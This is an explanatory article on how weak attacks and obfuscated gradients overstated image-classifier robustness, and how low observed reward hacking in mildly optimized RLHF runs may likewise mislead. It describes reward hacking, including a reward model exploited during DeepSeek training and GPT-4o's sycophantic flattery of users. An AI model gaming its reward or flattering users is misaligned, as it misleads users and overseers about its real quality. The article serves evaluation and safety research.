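# Weak attacks, obfuscated gradients and what low rates of reward hacking can show

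## Background: adversarial examples, reward models and what a search can measure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or built, within stated limits, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Researchers who design defenses against such inputs test those defenses with attacks, which are procedures that search for adversarial examples. Reward hacking happens when a model in training raises its score in ways that do not serve the goal behind the score. People also judge the danger of reward hacking by what a search finds, and that search is usually the training run itself.

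A low count of failures can mean that few failures exist, or that the search is bad at finding them. Researchers working on adversarial examples repeatedly judged a defense to be sound because their attacks were too weak to break it. Someone who trains a language model with little optimization pressure, sees little reward hacking, and concludes that the reward has few flaws may be making the same mistake.

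### Adversarial examples and attacks

A phone stores a photo as a grid of colour values, each between 0 and 255. Carefully chosen shifts of up to 8 in each value can make an image-labelling program call a photo of a dog a "toaster" with high confidence, while a person still sees the same dog. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an altered image that is close to the original under some measure of distance and that the program gives a label different from the true one. The limit of 8 is one they used in their tests.

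That limit is part of the threat model, which defines what an attacker can see, what they may change, and by how much. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, white-box attacks should succeed at least as often.

The usual white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets more wrong, and on the gradient of that loss, which gives for each colour value the direction and rate at which a small change would raise it. The attack runs like this:

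1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move all the values a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has moved more than 8 from its original back to the edge of the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with step size $\alpha$, model $m_\theta$, true label $y$ and $\Pi$ for the projection:

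$$x \leftarrow \Pi\big(x + \alpha \nabla_x\, \ell(m_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

Athalye and colleagues ran this kind of search for between 100 and 10,000 rounds, until it converged. The method depends on step 2. If the gradients do not lead towards errors, PGD can fail to find adversarial examples even in a model that has many.

### What an attack measures

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put this problem into a definition. They begin with the quantity that a defender would like to know, the true adversarial risk. Write $N_\epsilon(x)$ for the set of all permitted alterations of an input $x$. Then

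$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell(m_\theta(x'), y)\Big]$$

$L$ is the average, over images, of the highest loss that any permitted alteration of the image can cause. If a wrong label counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, $L$ is the share of images for which some permitted alteration produces a wrong label.

Nobody can compute this for a realistic network, because there are far too many alterations to try. So researchers pick a particular attack $f$, which returns one altered image for each original, and measure the loss on those:

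$$\hat{L}(\theta, f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(m_\theta(f(\theta, x, y)), y)\big]$$

This surrogate is the figure that papers report. Obscurity is the difference between the two:

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

Suppose that 90 of 100 photos have an alteration that would fool the program, and that an attack finds such an alteration for 25 of those 90. The true risk is 0.90, the measured risk is 0.25, and the obscurity is 0.65, but a reader of the results sees only the measured risk.

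Any attack, however weak, gives a valid lower bound on the risk. The image it returns is one of the permitted alterations, so the loss there cannot exceed the loss at the worst of them, and this holds for the average as well as for each image. Any error in the surrogate therefore makes the defense look better than it is. By contrast, an ordinary test set can make a model look better or worse than it is, and the discrepancy shrinks as the set grows. Adding images does not correct the error from a weak attack, because the attack will miss the same kind of alteration on the new images.

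Obscurity is as hard to compute as the true risk, but a second attack can give a lower bound on it. If a stronger attack fools the program on 80 of the 100 photos, the obscurity to the weaker attack is at least 0.55. Uesato and colleagues did this with stronger attacks that reduced the accuracy of several published defenses to near zero. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to break a defense, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Only a mathematical proof can give an upper bound on the risk, and that bound holds only for the inputs and limits that the proof assumes.

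When robustness can't be proved, Uesato and colleagues recommend asking whether the evaluation would have detected adversarial examples if the model had any. One can often answer this before running anything, by looking at how the attack works. The same question is worth asking about a training run.

### Reward models and reinforcement learning

A language model that is learning from rewards is called a policy because it gives a probability to each possible response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments of its responses, typically choices between two answers to the same prompt, and train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. Finally, they train the first model to produce responses that the reward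 model scores highly.

Left unchecked, the last step can carry the policy a long way from the competent model it started as. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. It is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the policy often gives responses that the starting model would almost never give. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the starting model. According to Lambert, this KL penalty was still the most popular restraint in 2026, and researchers talk of a "KL budget", the amount of divergence a run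 can use.

Many recent runs use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the policy writes a group of answers and the scorer rates them all. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the successful answer's adjusted score is about +1.7 and the others' are about −0.6. Training then makes the successful answer more likely and the others less likely, while also applying the KL penalty. It doesn't reinforce answers that the policy never writes, however highly the scorer would have rated them.

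The scorer does not have to be a learned model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large GRPO run on mathematics and code in which simple rules checked final answers and test cases checked programs. The run sampled 16 answers per question and used a KL coefficient of 0.001, compared with 64 and 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. It also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty restrained drift within each 400-step stretch but set no fixed limit on the total.

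### Reward hacking

Most people who use chatbots have met a mild form of the problem in flattery, which can raise a model's reward score while leaving the user worse off. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model agree with its users to an extreme degree. Lambert describes a user who told it that they felt like both a god and a prophet, and got an admiring reply. According to Lambert, training can strengthen this habit when preference data give too much weight to sounding supportive and too little to being accurate.

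*DeepSeek-R1* reports that when DeepSeek trained against its reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, got worse. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks. In the last stage of training, which lasted 1,700 steps, it used preference-based rewards only for the final 400.

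Stopping early in this way is a form of mild reinforcement learning, which here means training with a strong KL penalty, few steps, early stopping or little exploration. It can be a sensible precaution, but it also means that the training run searched less.

Studying overoptimization requires two scores, the one that training maximizes (the proxy reward) and a more trusted measure of quality (the gold reward). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set up the standard experiment. A "gold-standard" reward model replaced human judges and supplied the labels for training a proxy reward model. The experimenters could then optimize a policy against the proxy, track both scores as the policy moved away from its starting point, and measure overoptimization by the gap between them.

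### Obscurity for a reward model

Uesato and colleagues wrote about classifiers. The definition that follows carries their subtraction over to reward models by analogy, and the step is an extension made here, without their authority. Write $g(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward of a policy minus its average gold reward, with both on the same scale. Fix a budget $B$, such as a maximum KL divergence from the starting model, and let $\Pi_B$ be all the policies within it. If a training run $T$ that keeps to the budget ends at the policy $\pi_T$, then

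$$\text{Obscurity}(T) = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_B} g(\pi) - g(\pi_T)$$

The first term is the largest gap that any policy within the budget could reach. It measures the scorer's exploitability, meaning how much reward hacking is possible within that budget, whether or not anyone has found it. The second term is the gap that this run reached. Since $\pi_T$ is one of the policies in the set, the same lower-bound argument applies, and the observed gap cannot exceed the exploitability.

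The closest published work is Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which defines the same first term and calls it a measure of capacity, "not a claim about what a particular optimizer will find". Wahi also warns that the gap depends on the units of the two scores. A proxy equal to the gold reward plus a constant differs from it on every response, yet ranks all responses correctly. The subtraction above cancels such a constant but not a difference in scale, so obscurity figures from two unrelated reward models are not comparable.

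Wahi's paper contains a toy case small enough to calculate exactly. It has five possible outputs. The proxy badly overrates two of them, which are poor in quality and rare under the starting policy (3.5% and 0.5% of outputs). The table shows the results of KL-regularized optimization against that proxy. Wahi gives the gold rewards of the starting policy and the two optimized policies, and the other entries are calculated from the same inputs.

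| Policy | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Optimized to the peak of gold reward | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Largest gap at that same KL divergence | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Optimized much harder | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

In the second row, quality has more than doubled and the gap is only 0.12. But another policy at the same distance from the start has a gap of 0.34, so the obscurity of this run is about 0.22.

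The third row also shows a weakness in the analogy. Its policy has a lower proxy reward than the one in the second row, so a run that maximizes the proxy within this budget would never end at it. PGD increases the same loss that defines adversarial risk, whereas training increases the proxy, which honest improvement in the work also raises. Some of a run's obscurity is therefore harmless as long as the budget stays fixed. It becomes a problem with a larger budget, as in the last row, where the optimizer has shifted to the overrated outputs and gold reward has dropped from 0.67 to 0.40.

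The photo of the dog has a known label, whereas gold reward in practice comes from expert reviewers, separate tests or another model, and a gold measure with the same blind spot as the proxy will also miss the hack. For reward models, however, there is a limit on how much the gap between proxy and gold reward can grow. If the proxy's error on any single response stays within a range of width $M$, Wahi shows that a policy at KL divergence $d$ can widen the gap by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$. In the toy case, this bound is 0.76, while the true maximum is about 0.35. With $M = 1$, guaranteeing that the gap grows by no more than 0.1 requires a KL divergence of 0.02 or less, which leaves the policy very little room to improve.

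### Can a reward be free of hacks?

If developers could build a proxy with nothing to exploit, the strength of the search would not matter. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, showed how little hope there is of that. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains a pair $\pi, \pi'$ that the two rank in opposite ways:

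$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are a policy's expected totals under each reward.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner cares equally about all three. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists among robots that follow a fixed plan, but one does exist if robots may act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 by the owner's values. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and also cleans the attic nine times in ten, scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 by the owner's values.

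Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose their actions at random), a pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value, or the two are equivalent, ranking all policies identically. The proof is easiest when a policy may toss a coin at the outset and then follow either the best available policy or the worst. Any other policy has the same value as some such mixture under the first reward, and as some such mixture, possibly a different one, under the second. If the two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, so the pair is hackable. If they never differ for any policy, the rewards are equivalent. The result also holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered.

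Finite sets of policies allow interesting unhackable pairs. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small missing condition to that part of the theory and gives a more general proof of the main theorem. But language models sample their words, and training can shift the probabilities by any amount, so the finite case gives little reason to expect unhackable rewards for them.

The theorem is strong partly because the definition is strict. A pair is hackable even if the only reversal is a small one between two policies that no training run would visit, and Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise points out that hackability doesn't determine whether the policy that comes out of training will be good or bad. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025)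 describes both the strict definition and a looser one by Laidlaw and colleagues. The looser one considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, and counts such a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the starting policy. Wahi's toy proxy is hackable under this definition, because unlimited optimization would lead to a policy that always produces the output with the highest proxy score, whose gold reward is 0.10. Both optimized policies in the table, however, still do better than the starting policy.

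Almost any realistic proxy has hacks somewhere, so the practical question is which ones a given search can reach. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must prevent hacking by restricting the possible policies or by limiting optimization. Mild reinforcement learning limits optimization, and this may work well for the model it produces. But the low hacking rate then depends on both the scorer and the limits, so a developer who later trains harder against the same scorer cannot count on it. The rate alone doesn't show how much is due to a sound reward and how much to a weak search.

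## How defenses hid their weaknesses from gradient-based attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD) can fail because a defense has made the gradient of the loss useless for finding adversarial examples, even though those examples still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. It can develop during training, when a network learns weights that make the gradients point the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients only for masking caused by a defense's design, whether or not the designer intended it.

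"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three ways a defense can hide its weaknesses from gradient-based attacks. Its gradients can be missing or wrong ("shattered"), change at random each time the model runs ("stochastic"), or become too large or too small to use ("exploding" or "vanishing"). For each problem, the paper gives a technique that recovers a direction the attack can use.

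### Shattered gradients

Many defenses use a preprocessing step $g$ to clean an image $x$, changing it slightly, before an ordinary classifier $f$ labels it, so the defended model computes $f(g(x))$. One group of defenses compressed the image as a JPEG, reduced the number of colour levels, or rebuilt the image from small patches of clean images. Their designers hoped this would remove the attacker's tiny changes. But these steps involve rounding or choosing the best-fitting patch, which have no useful derivative.

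A single colour value is enough to show the problem. Put it on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the defense round it to the nearest tenth. The original value is 0.42, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.15. Suppose that the loss is $u^2$, where $u$ is the rounded value, and that the classifier gets the label wrong once $u$ reaches 0.6. An adversarial example exists, because the attacker may raise the value to 0.57, which rounds to 0.6. PGD starting from 0.42 never finds it. The rounded value there is 0.4, and the chain rule gives

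$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\ell(g(x)) = \ell'(g(x)) \cdot g'(x) = 0.8 \times 0 = 0$$

Rounding is flat almost everywhere. Changing an input from 0.42 to 0.421 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and the attack never changes the input, however many steps it runs.

The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker computes the model's output with the real rounding step, but replaces that step with something smooth when computing the gradient. Since a cleaning step leaves the image nearly unchanged, $g(x) \approx x$, the simplest replacement is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

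$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In the example, the gradient becomes $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$. This is positive, so steps of 0.05 move the value up to 0.47, then 0.52, then 0.57. The real defense rounds 0.57 to 0.6 and gives the wrong label. The approximate slope only had to point roughly the right way over several steps. Because it is inexact, BPDA usually needs more rounds than ordinary PGD.

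The replacement can be a function other than the identity. Thermometer encoding, another defense from the same period, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 as the value passes a level, so it has no slope for an attack to follow. The defended model still got 50% of images right under an attack that its designers built for these codes. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a gradual ramp when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%. When they also used the ramp to compute the model's output, the attack became many times less effective, presumably because it was then searching for mistakes in a different model.

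An attacker can sometimes avoid the broken gradient. One detector flagged adversarial examples using local intrinsic dimensionality, a statistic that depends on how far an input lies from its nearest neighbours. Its designers tried to evade it by adding the statistic to the attack's loss, but every attempt failed. They had computed the gradient as if the nearest neighbours were fixed, when in fact the neighbours change as the attack alters the image. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and generated images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

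### Stochastic gradients

Other defenses make the model behave differently on each run. Stochastic activation pruning switches off some of the network's units at random, with odds that depend on how active each unit is. Another defense randomly resizes and pads the image before classifying it. The attacker knows how the defense draws its random numbers but not which ones it will draw next.

Suppose a defense picks one of two transformations with equal probability, and the slope of the loss with respect to some colour value is +3 under one and −1 under the other. The average slope is +1, so raising the value helps the attacker on average. But a common form of PGD uses only the sign of the slope and moves a fixed distance at each step. If it samples one transformation per step, it raises the value half the time and lowers it half the time, so on average the value doesn't change.

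Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages before stepping. If $t$ is a transformation drawn from the distribution $T$, the attacker wants the gradient of the average output, and this equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

In the example the average slope is +1, so the attack moves up. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning. After they also fixed a division by numbers very close to zero, accuracy fell to 0%. The original evaluation had taken only one step along one random gradient.

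The designers of random resizing had come closer to a proper test. Their best attack averaged over a small fixed set of resizing patterns and reduced the model's accuracy to 32.8%. The attack overfitted to those patterns, so its images fooled the model under them but failed under others. The designers dismissed an attack over a larger set as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an image counted as adversarial only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten.

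### Exploding and vanishing gradients

Some defenses run a long optimization on each input before classifying it. PixelDefend uses a generative model of ordinary images to move each input towards a more probable image nearby. Defense-GAN uses a generator $G$ that turns a short code $z$ into an image. It searches for the code whose image $G(z)$ is closest to the input, then classifies that image instead.

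To compute a gradient through such a loop, the attacker has to multiply the slopes of all its steps, and the result can become too small or too large to help choose a direction. Over 100 steps, a gradient that halves at each step shrinks to about $8 \times 10^{-31}$ of its original size, and one that grows by half at each step increases by a factor of about $4 \times 10^{17}$.

Reparameterization gets around the loop by searching only among inputs that the loop would leave alone. The attacker finds a differentiable function $h$ such that

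$$x = h(z), \qquad g(h(z)) = h(z) \ \text{ for all } z$$

The defended model's output is then $f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$, so the attacker can compute the gradient without differentiating through the loop. For instance, if $g$ moved every point in a plane to the nearest point on the unit circle, the attacker could set $h(z) = (\cos z, \sin z)$ and search over the angle $z$. For Defense-GAN, the natural choice of $h$ is the generator.

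In theory each problem has a matching technique, but in practice reparameterization did not break Defense-GAN or PixelDefend. For Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues searched over codes for pictures that were close to the original digit and that the classifier got wrong. They succeeded on every image, with changes about 1.46 times as large as an undefended classifier required. But this result assumes that Defense-GAN always finds the closest picture. Its real search is imprecise, and it changed the adversarial pictures enough that they no longer fooled the classifier. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA against the working defense, and fooled it on 45% of images. They also used BPDA for PixelDefend.

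Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, finished the job in a revision dated 2019. They searched over codes again, but asked for a picture that would fool the classifier on average after small random shifts:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_z\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathcal{L}\Big(C\Big(G(z) + \tfrac{\sigma \tau}{\|\tau\|}\Big), \text{true label}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $C$ is the classifier, $\tau$ is random noise, $\sigma$ sets the size of the shift, and $G(z)$ must stay within the permitted distance of the original image. A picture that still fools the classifier after random shifts is more likely to fool it after an imprecise search. Defense-GAN's claimed accuracy was 96%, which BPDA had reduced to 55%. This attack, which combines reparameterization with EOT, reduced it to 3% within the same limit.

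### The ICLR 2018 defenses

These defenses all come from the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues attacked each defense within the limits its paper had set, so a successful attack contradicted the paper's own claim.

| Defense | Problem with the gradient | Original evaluation | Accuracy under the new tests |
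|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | Over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | Adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | One-step attack only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | 96% | 55% |
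| Adversarial training | None found | About 47% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | 16% | 15% |

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks broke six of those completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially. The rows are not a ranking, because the papers used different images and limits. Some used CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, some used the larger photos of ImageNet, and Defense-GAN used handwritten digits. Local intrinsic dimensionality was also presented as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a finished defense.

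All nine papers had claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model, but the designers used that access poorly when testing their defenses. Several ran a gradient attack, saw it fail, and took the failure as evidence that the defense worked.

### Why adversarial training held

The best of the surviving defenses was the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues. It changes what the model learns from. In each round of training, the developer attacks the current model with PGD and then trains it to classify the resulting images correctly:

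$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in [-\epsilon, \epsilon]^N} \ell(x + \delta;\, y;\, F_\theta) \Big]$$

Adversarial training minimizes the adversarial risk, where $\epsilon$ limits the change to each colour value, and uses PGD to estimate the inner maximum. It adds no rounding, randomness or long loop to the finished model, so nothing in its design blocks the gradient.

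Gradient attacks do work against Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained model. On CIFAR-10, changes of about 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale reduce its accuracy to 47%. This robustness is modest, but stronger attacks did not reduce it further. Madry and colleagues had also run all the checks for masked gradients described below. Athalye and colleagues note that the method was hard to apply to a dataset as large as ImageNet, and that training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others.

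The robustness gained from adversarial training depends heavily on the attack used in training. The designers of thermometer encoding also combined it with adversarial training, generating the training images with their own attack on the codes. They reported 80% accuracy, but BPDA reduced that to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone. The training had improved the model's robustness to a weak attack much more than to a strong one. Uesato and colleagues cite a related case in which adversarial training with a one-step attack led the network to mask its gradients.

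Adversarial training does not always prevent gradient masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness testing, cites work by Li and colleagues on TRADES, a widely used variant. They found that some training settings caused gradient masking, which made models look more robust than they were.

### A search without gradients

Uesato and colleagues reached much the same conclusion at about the same time by a different route. If the gradient might be misleading, one can leave it alone and measure how the output changes when the image moves by a visible amount. They used a method from the 1990s called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). It works on the margin $J$, which is the model's score for the true label minus its highest score for any other label. The margin is negative when the model gets the image wrong, so the attack tries to lower it:

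1. For every colour value in the image, pick +1 or −1 at random. Together these form a direction $v$.
2. Run the model twice, on the image shifted by a small distance $\delta$ along $v$ and on the image shifted by the same distance the opposite way.
3. Divide the difference between the two margins by $2\delta$ and multiply by $v$. This gives a rough estimate of every slope at once.
4. Repeat with many random directions and average the estimates.
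5. Take a step that lowers the margin, pull the image back within the limit, and start again.

It may seem odd that two runs of the model can say anything about the slopes of thousands of colour values. For value number $j$, one estimate is approximately

$$\frac{J(x + \delta v) - J(x - \delta v)}{2\delta}\, v_j \;\approx\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_j} + \sum_{k \neq j} v_j v_k \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_k}$$

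The first term is the slope the attacker wants. The rest is noise from the other values, which averages out over many directions because each product $v_j v_k$ is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

The rounding example shows why this can succeed where PGD fails. With $\delta = 0.05$, the attacker tries 0.47 and 0.37. They round to 0.5 and 0.4, so the losses are 0.25 and 0.16, and the estimated slope is $(0.25 - 0.16)/0.1 = 0.9$. That is close to the 0.8 that BPDA gave, and the attacker did not need to know that the defense rounds its input. With $\delta = 0.01$, however, both values round to 0.4 and the estimate is zero again, so a search without gradients can still fail if its steps are too small.

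An attack that samples too few random directions per step can make an undefended model look substantially robust. When Uesato and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet model with 256 directions per step, it kept 29% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 21% with 512 directions, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192. They used 8,192 directions and up to 100 steps in their main experiments.

They attacked four defenses whose designs they expected to hide adversarial examples from the original tests, and one, adversarial training, that they did not suspect of this. The attacks could change each pixel value, on a 0–255 scale, by at most 8 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for ImageNet.

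| Defense | Images | Accuracy under the original kind of test | Stronger attack | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | SPSA | Under 10% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | PGD on the whole system | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | Gradient descent on the average over the randomness | About 1% |
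| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

The original kind of test for PixelDefend took images that fooled the undefended classifier and passed them to the defended one. There is little reason to expect such images to fool a system that cleans its input first. SPSA attacked the complete system, including the cleaning loop. The loop made each run take so much computation that Uesato and colleagues could test only 100 images, and they used their own faster version of the cleaning step, so the exact figure is uncertain. But Athalye and colleagues reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% with BPDA, and two such different methods are unlikely to agree by chance.

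Ordinary PGD was enough to break the guided denoiser, without SPSA. The denoiser is a neural network that cleans an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. It had won a public contest against more than 100 attacks whose makers did not know which defense they would face. Its own "white-box" test used images made to fool the undefended classifier. The denoiser is differentiable from end to end, but nobody had used its gradients to attack it. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, accuracy fell from 75% to 0%.

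They found the same with a detector that used a generative model to flag improbable images. It caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial examples while wrongly flagging 1% of clean images. When the attack was optimized to produce images that the model rated as probable, as well as wrong labels, the detector caught none of them.

Adversarial training gave a different result. SPSA left it at 51% accuracy, making SPSA slightly weaker than PGD here, and succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. On most images the two methods found changes of about the same strength. Uesato and colleagues call this "far from conclusive", but it is the result to expect if PGD was already finding nearly the worst changes within the limit.

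### Five warning signs

A researcher can spot some masked gradients without designing a new attack. Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms, each of which should be impossible if the attacks are working properly. A search with more steps, more information or a larger space to explore should do at least as well as a more limited one. The same reasoning applies to any search, including one for flaws in a reward model.

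1. **A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.** An iterative attack can do whatever a one-step attack does and then improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a point where every small move lowers the loss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses, recommends plotting the loss after each round, since a loss that jumps around can mean that the steps are too large.
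2. **A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.** Extra access should never make an attack weaker. Adversarially trained thermometer encoding had this symptom in its own paper. The model kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack, but only 67% on images made to fool a different model.
3. **An attack with no limit on its changes does not always succeed.** Without a limit, the attacker could replace the dog with a photo of an actual toaster. A limit of half the colour range is already enough to turn every picture into the same solid grey, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out, and no classifier can do better than guess on those. Yet in the original tests of Defense-GAN, an unlimited attack fooled the strongest model on fewer than 5% of images.
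4. **Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.** A guided search should beat a blind one. In the rounding example, about one random value in fifteen within the limit rounds to 0.6 and fools the classifier, while PGD from the original value never moves. For real images the suggested test is 100,000 or more random changes.
5. **A larger limit does not make the attack more successful.** Every change allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one, so the success rate should never fall, and a much larger limit should raise it clearly. If the curve is flat, the attack isn't using the extra room.

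These symptoms are evidence that the attack is flawed, which weakens any conclusion based on it. They don't directly show that the defense is weak. A researcher who sees one should fix the attack and measure again.

### Defenses that passed the checks

Athalye and colleagues warned that the five symptoms might not cover every case of masking. Researchers still began to use them as a checklist, and concluded that their defenses were really robust if they showed none of the five. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) cited eight papers that argued this way and looked for a counterexample among them.

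Popovic and colleagues tested parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside the network and learns how much to add during adversarial training. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs of obfuscated gradients. Popovic and colleagues trained an image classifier with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, allowing changes of up to 4 on the 0–255 scale to each pixel value. Under ten steps of PGD, the classifier kept 50.94% accuracy without noise and 60.60% with it. When they averaged the gradient over 25 random draws at each step, as EOT prescribes, the noisy version's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the version without noise. The same reversal appeared in all 16 configurations they tried, across two types of network.

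The checklist probably missed the weakness because the noise blurred the gradient without destroying it. Ten steps of PGD still did better than a single step, which left accuracy at 71.24%, so the first warning sign was absent. All five checks compare one attack with another. If a defense weakens several attacks but leaves their order unchanged, none of the checks will flag it, even if the strongest of those attacks is far from the true worst case. Here that gap was at least 16 percentage points.

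Most of the model's robustness came from adversarial training and survived the better attack, but the claimed improvement from the noise disappeared.

Hedge Defense is a similar case. It shifts each input slightly before classifying it, in a direction that raises the loss for all classes together. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) introduced the method, checked for the five signs and found none. On one model, accuracy was 68.21% under a one-step attack and 58.99% under PGD, an iterative attack that is expected to be stronger. But the paper's main tests created the adversarial images against the classifier without the shift, and added the shift only afterwards. Comparing these attacks shows little about how well any of them handles the defense. The paper also tested an attack aimed at the shift, which lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, from 66.38% to 65.78%.

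Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that this attack had ignored the random starting point of the shift. They combined BPDA with EOT, using four random draws per step and a shortened version of the shift to save computation. They measured an accuracy of 61.0%, lower than both the reported 65.70% and the 63.0% of the underlying model without Hedge Defense. On two other models the defense made practically no difference: 59.2% with and without it on one, and 45.2% against 45.0% on the other.

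The better attacks lowered accuracy by about 16 points for the noise defense and about 5 points for Hedge Defense, far less than in 2018, when accuracy fell to zero. Partial masking in a fairly robust model is harder to notice than complete masking, and the five signs came from cases where gradients failed badly. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) similarly objects that a checklist mostly gives yes-or-no answers, which reveal little about how much masking is present, and proposes several graded measures instead.

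Gradient-free search remains a common additional check. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) ran SPSA alongside PGD on a range of simpler classifiers and took SPSA's weaker results as confirmation that the classifiers' gradients were not masked. SPSA did better than PGD on one type of model, which revealed masking. That finding is convincing, but the negative results deserve more caution because the experiments used only 16 or 32 random directions per step, compared with 8,192 in Uesato and colleagues' experiments. The images were smaller, so fewer directions may have been enough, but if the SPSA attack was weak, its losing to PGD is little evidence that the gradients were not masked.

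### Planting an adversarial example

All of these checks depend on a symptom appearing. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed a more active test, which runs the attack on a model that certainly has an adversarial example and checks whether the attack finds it.

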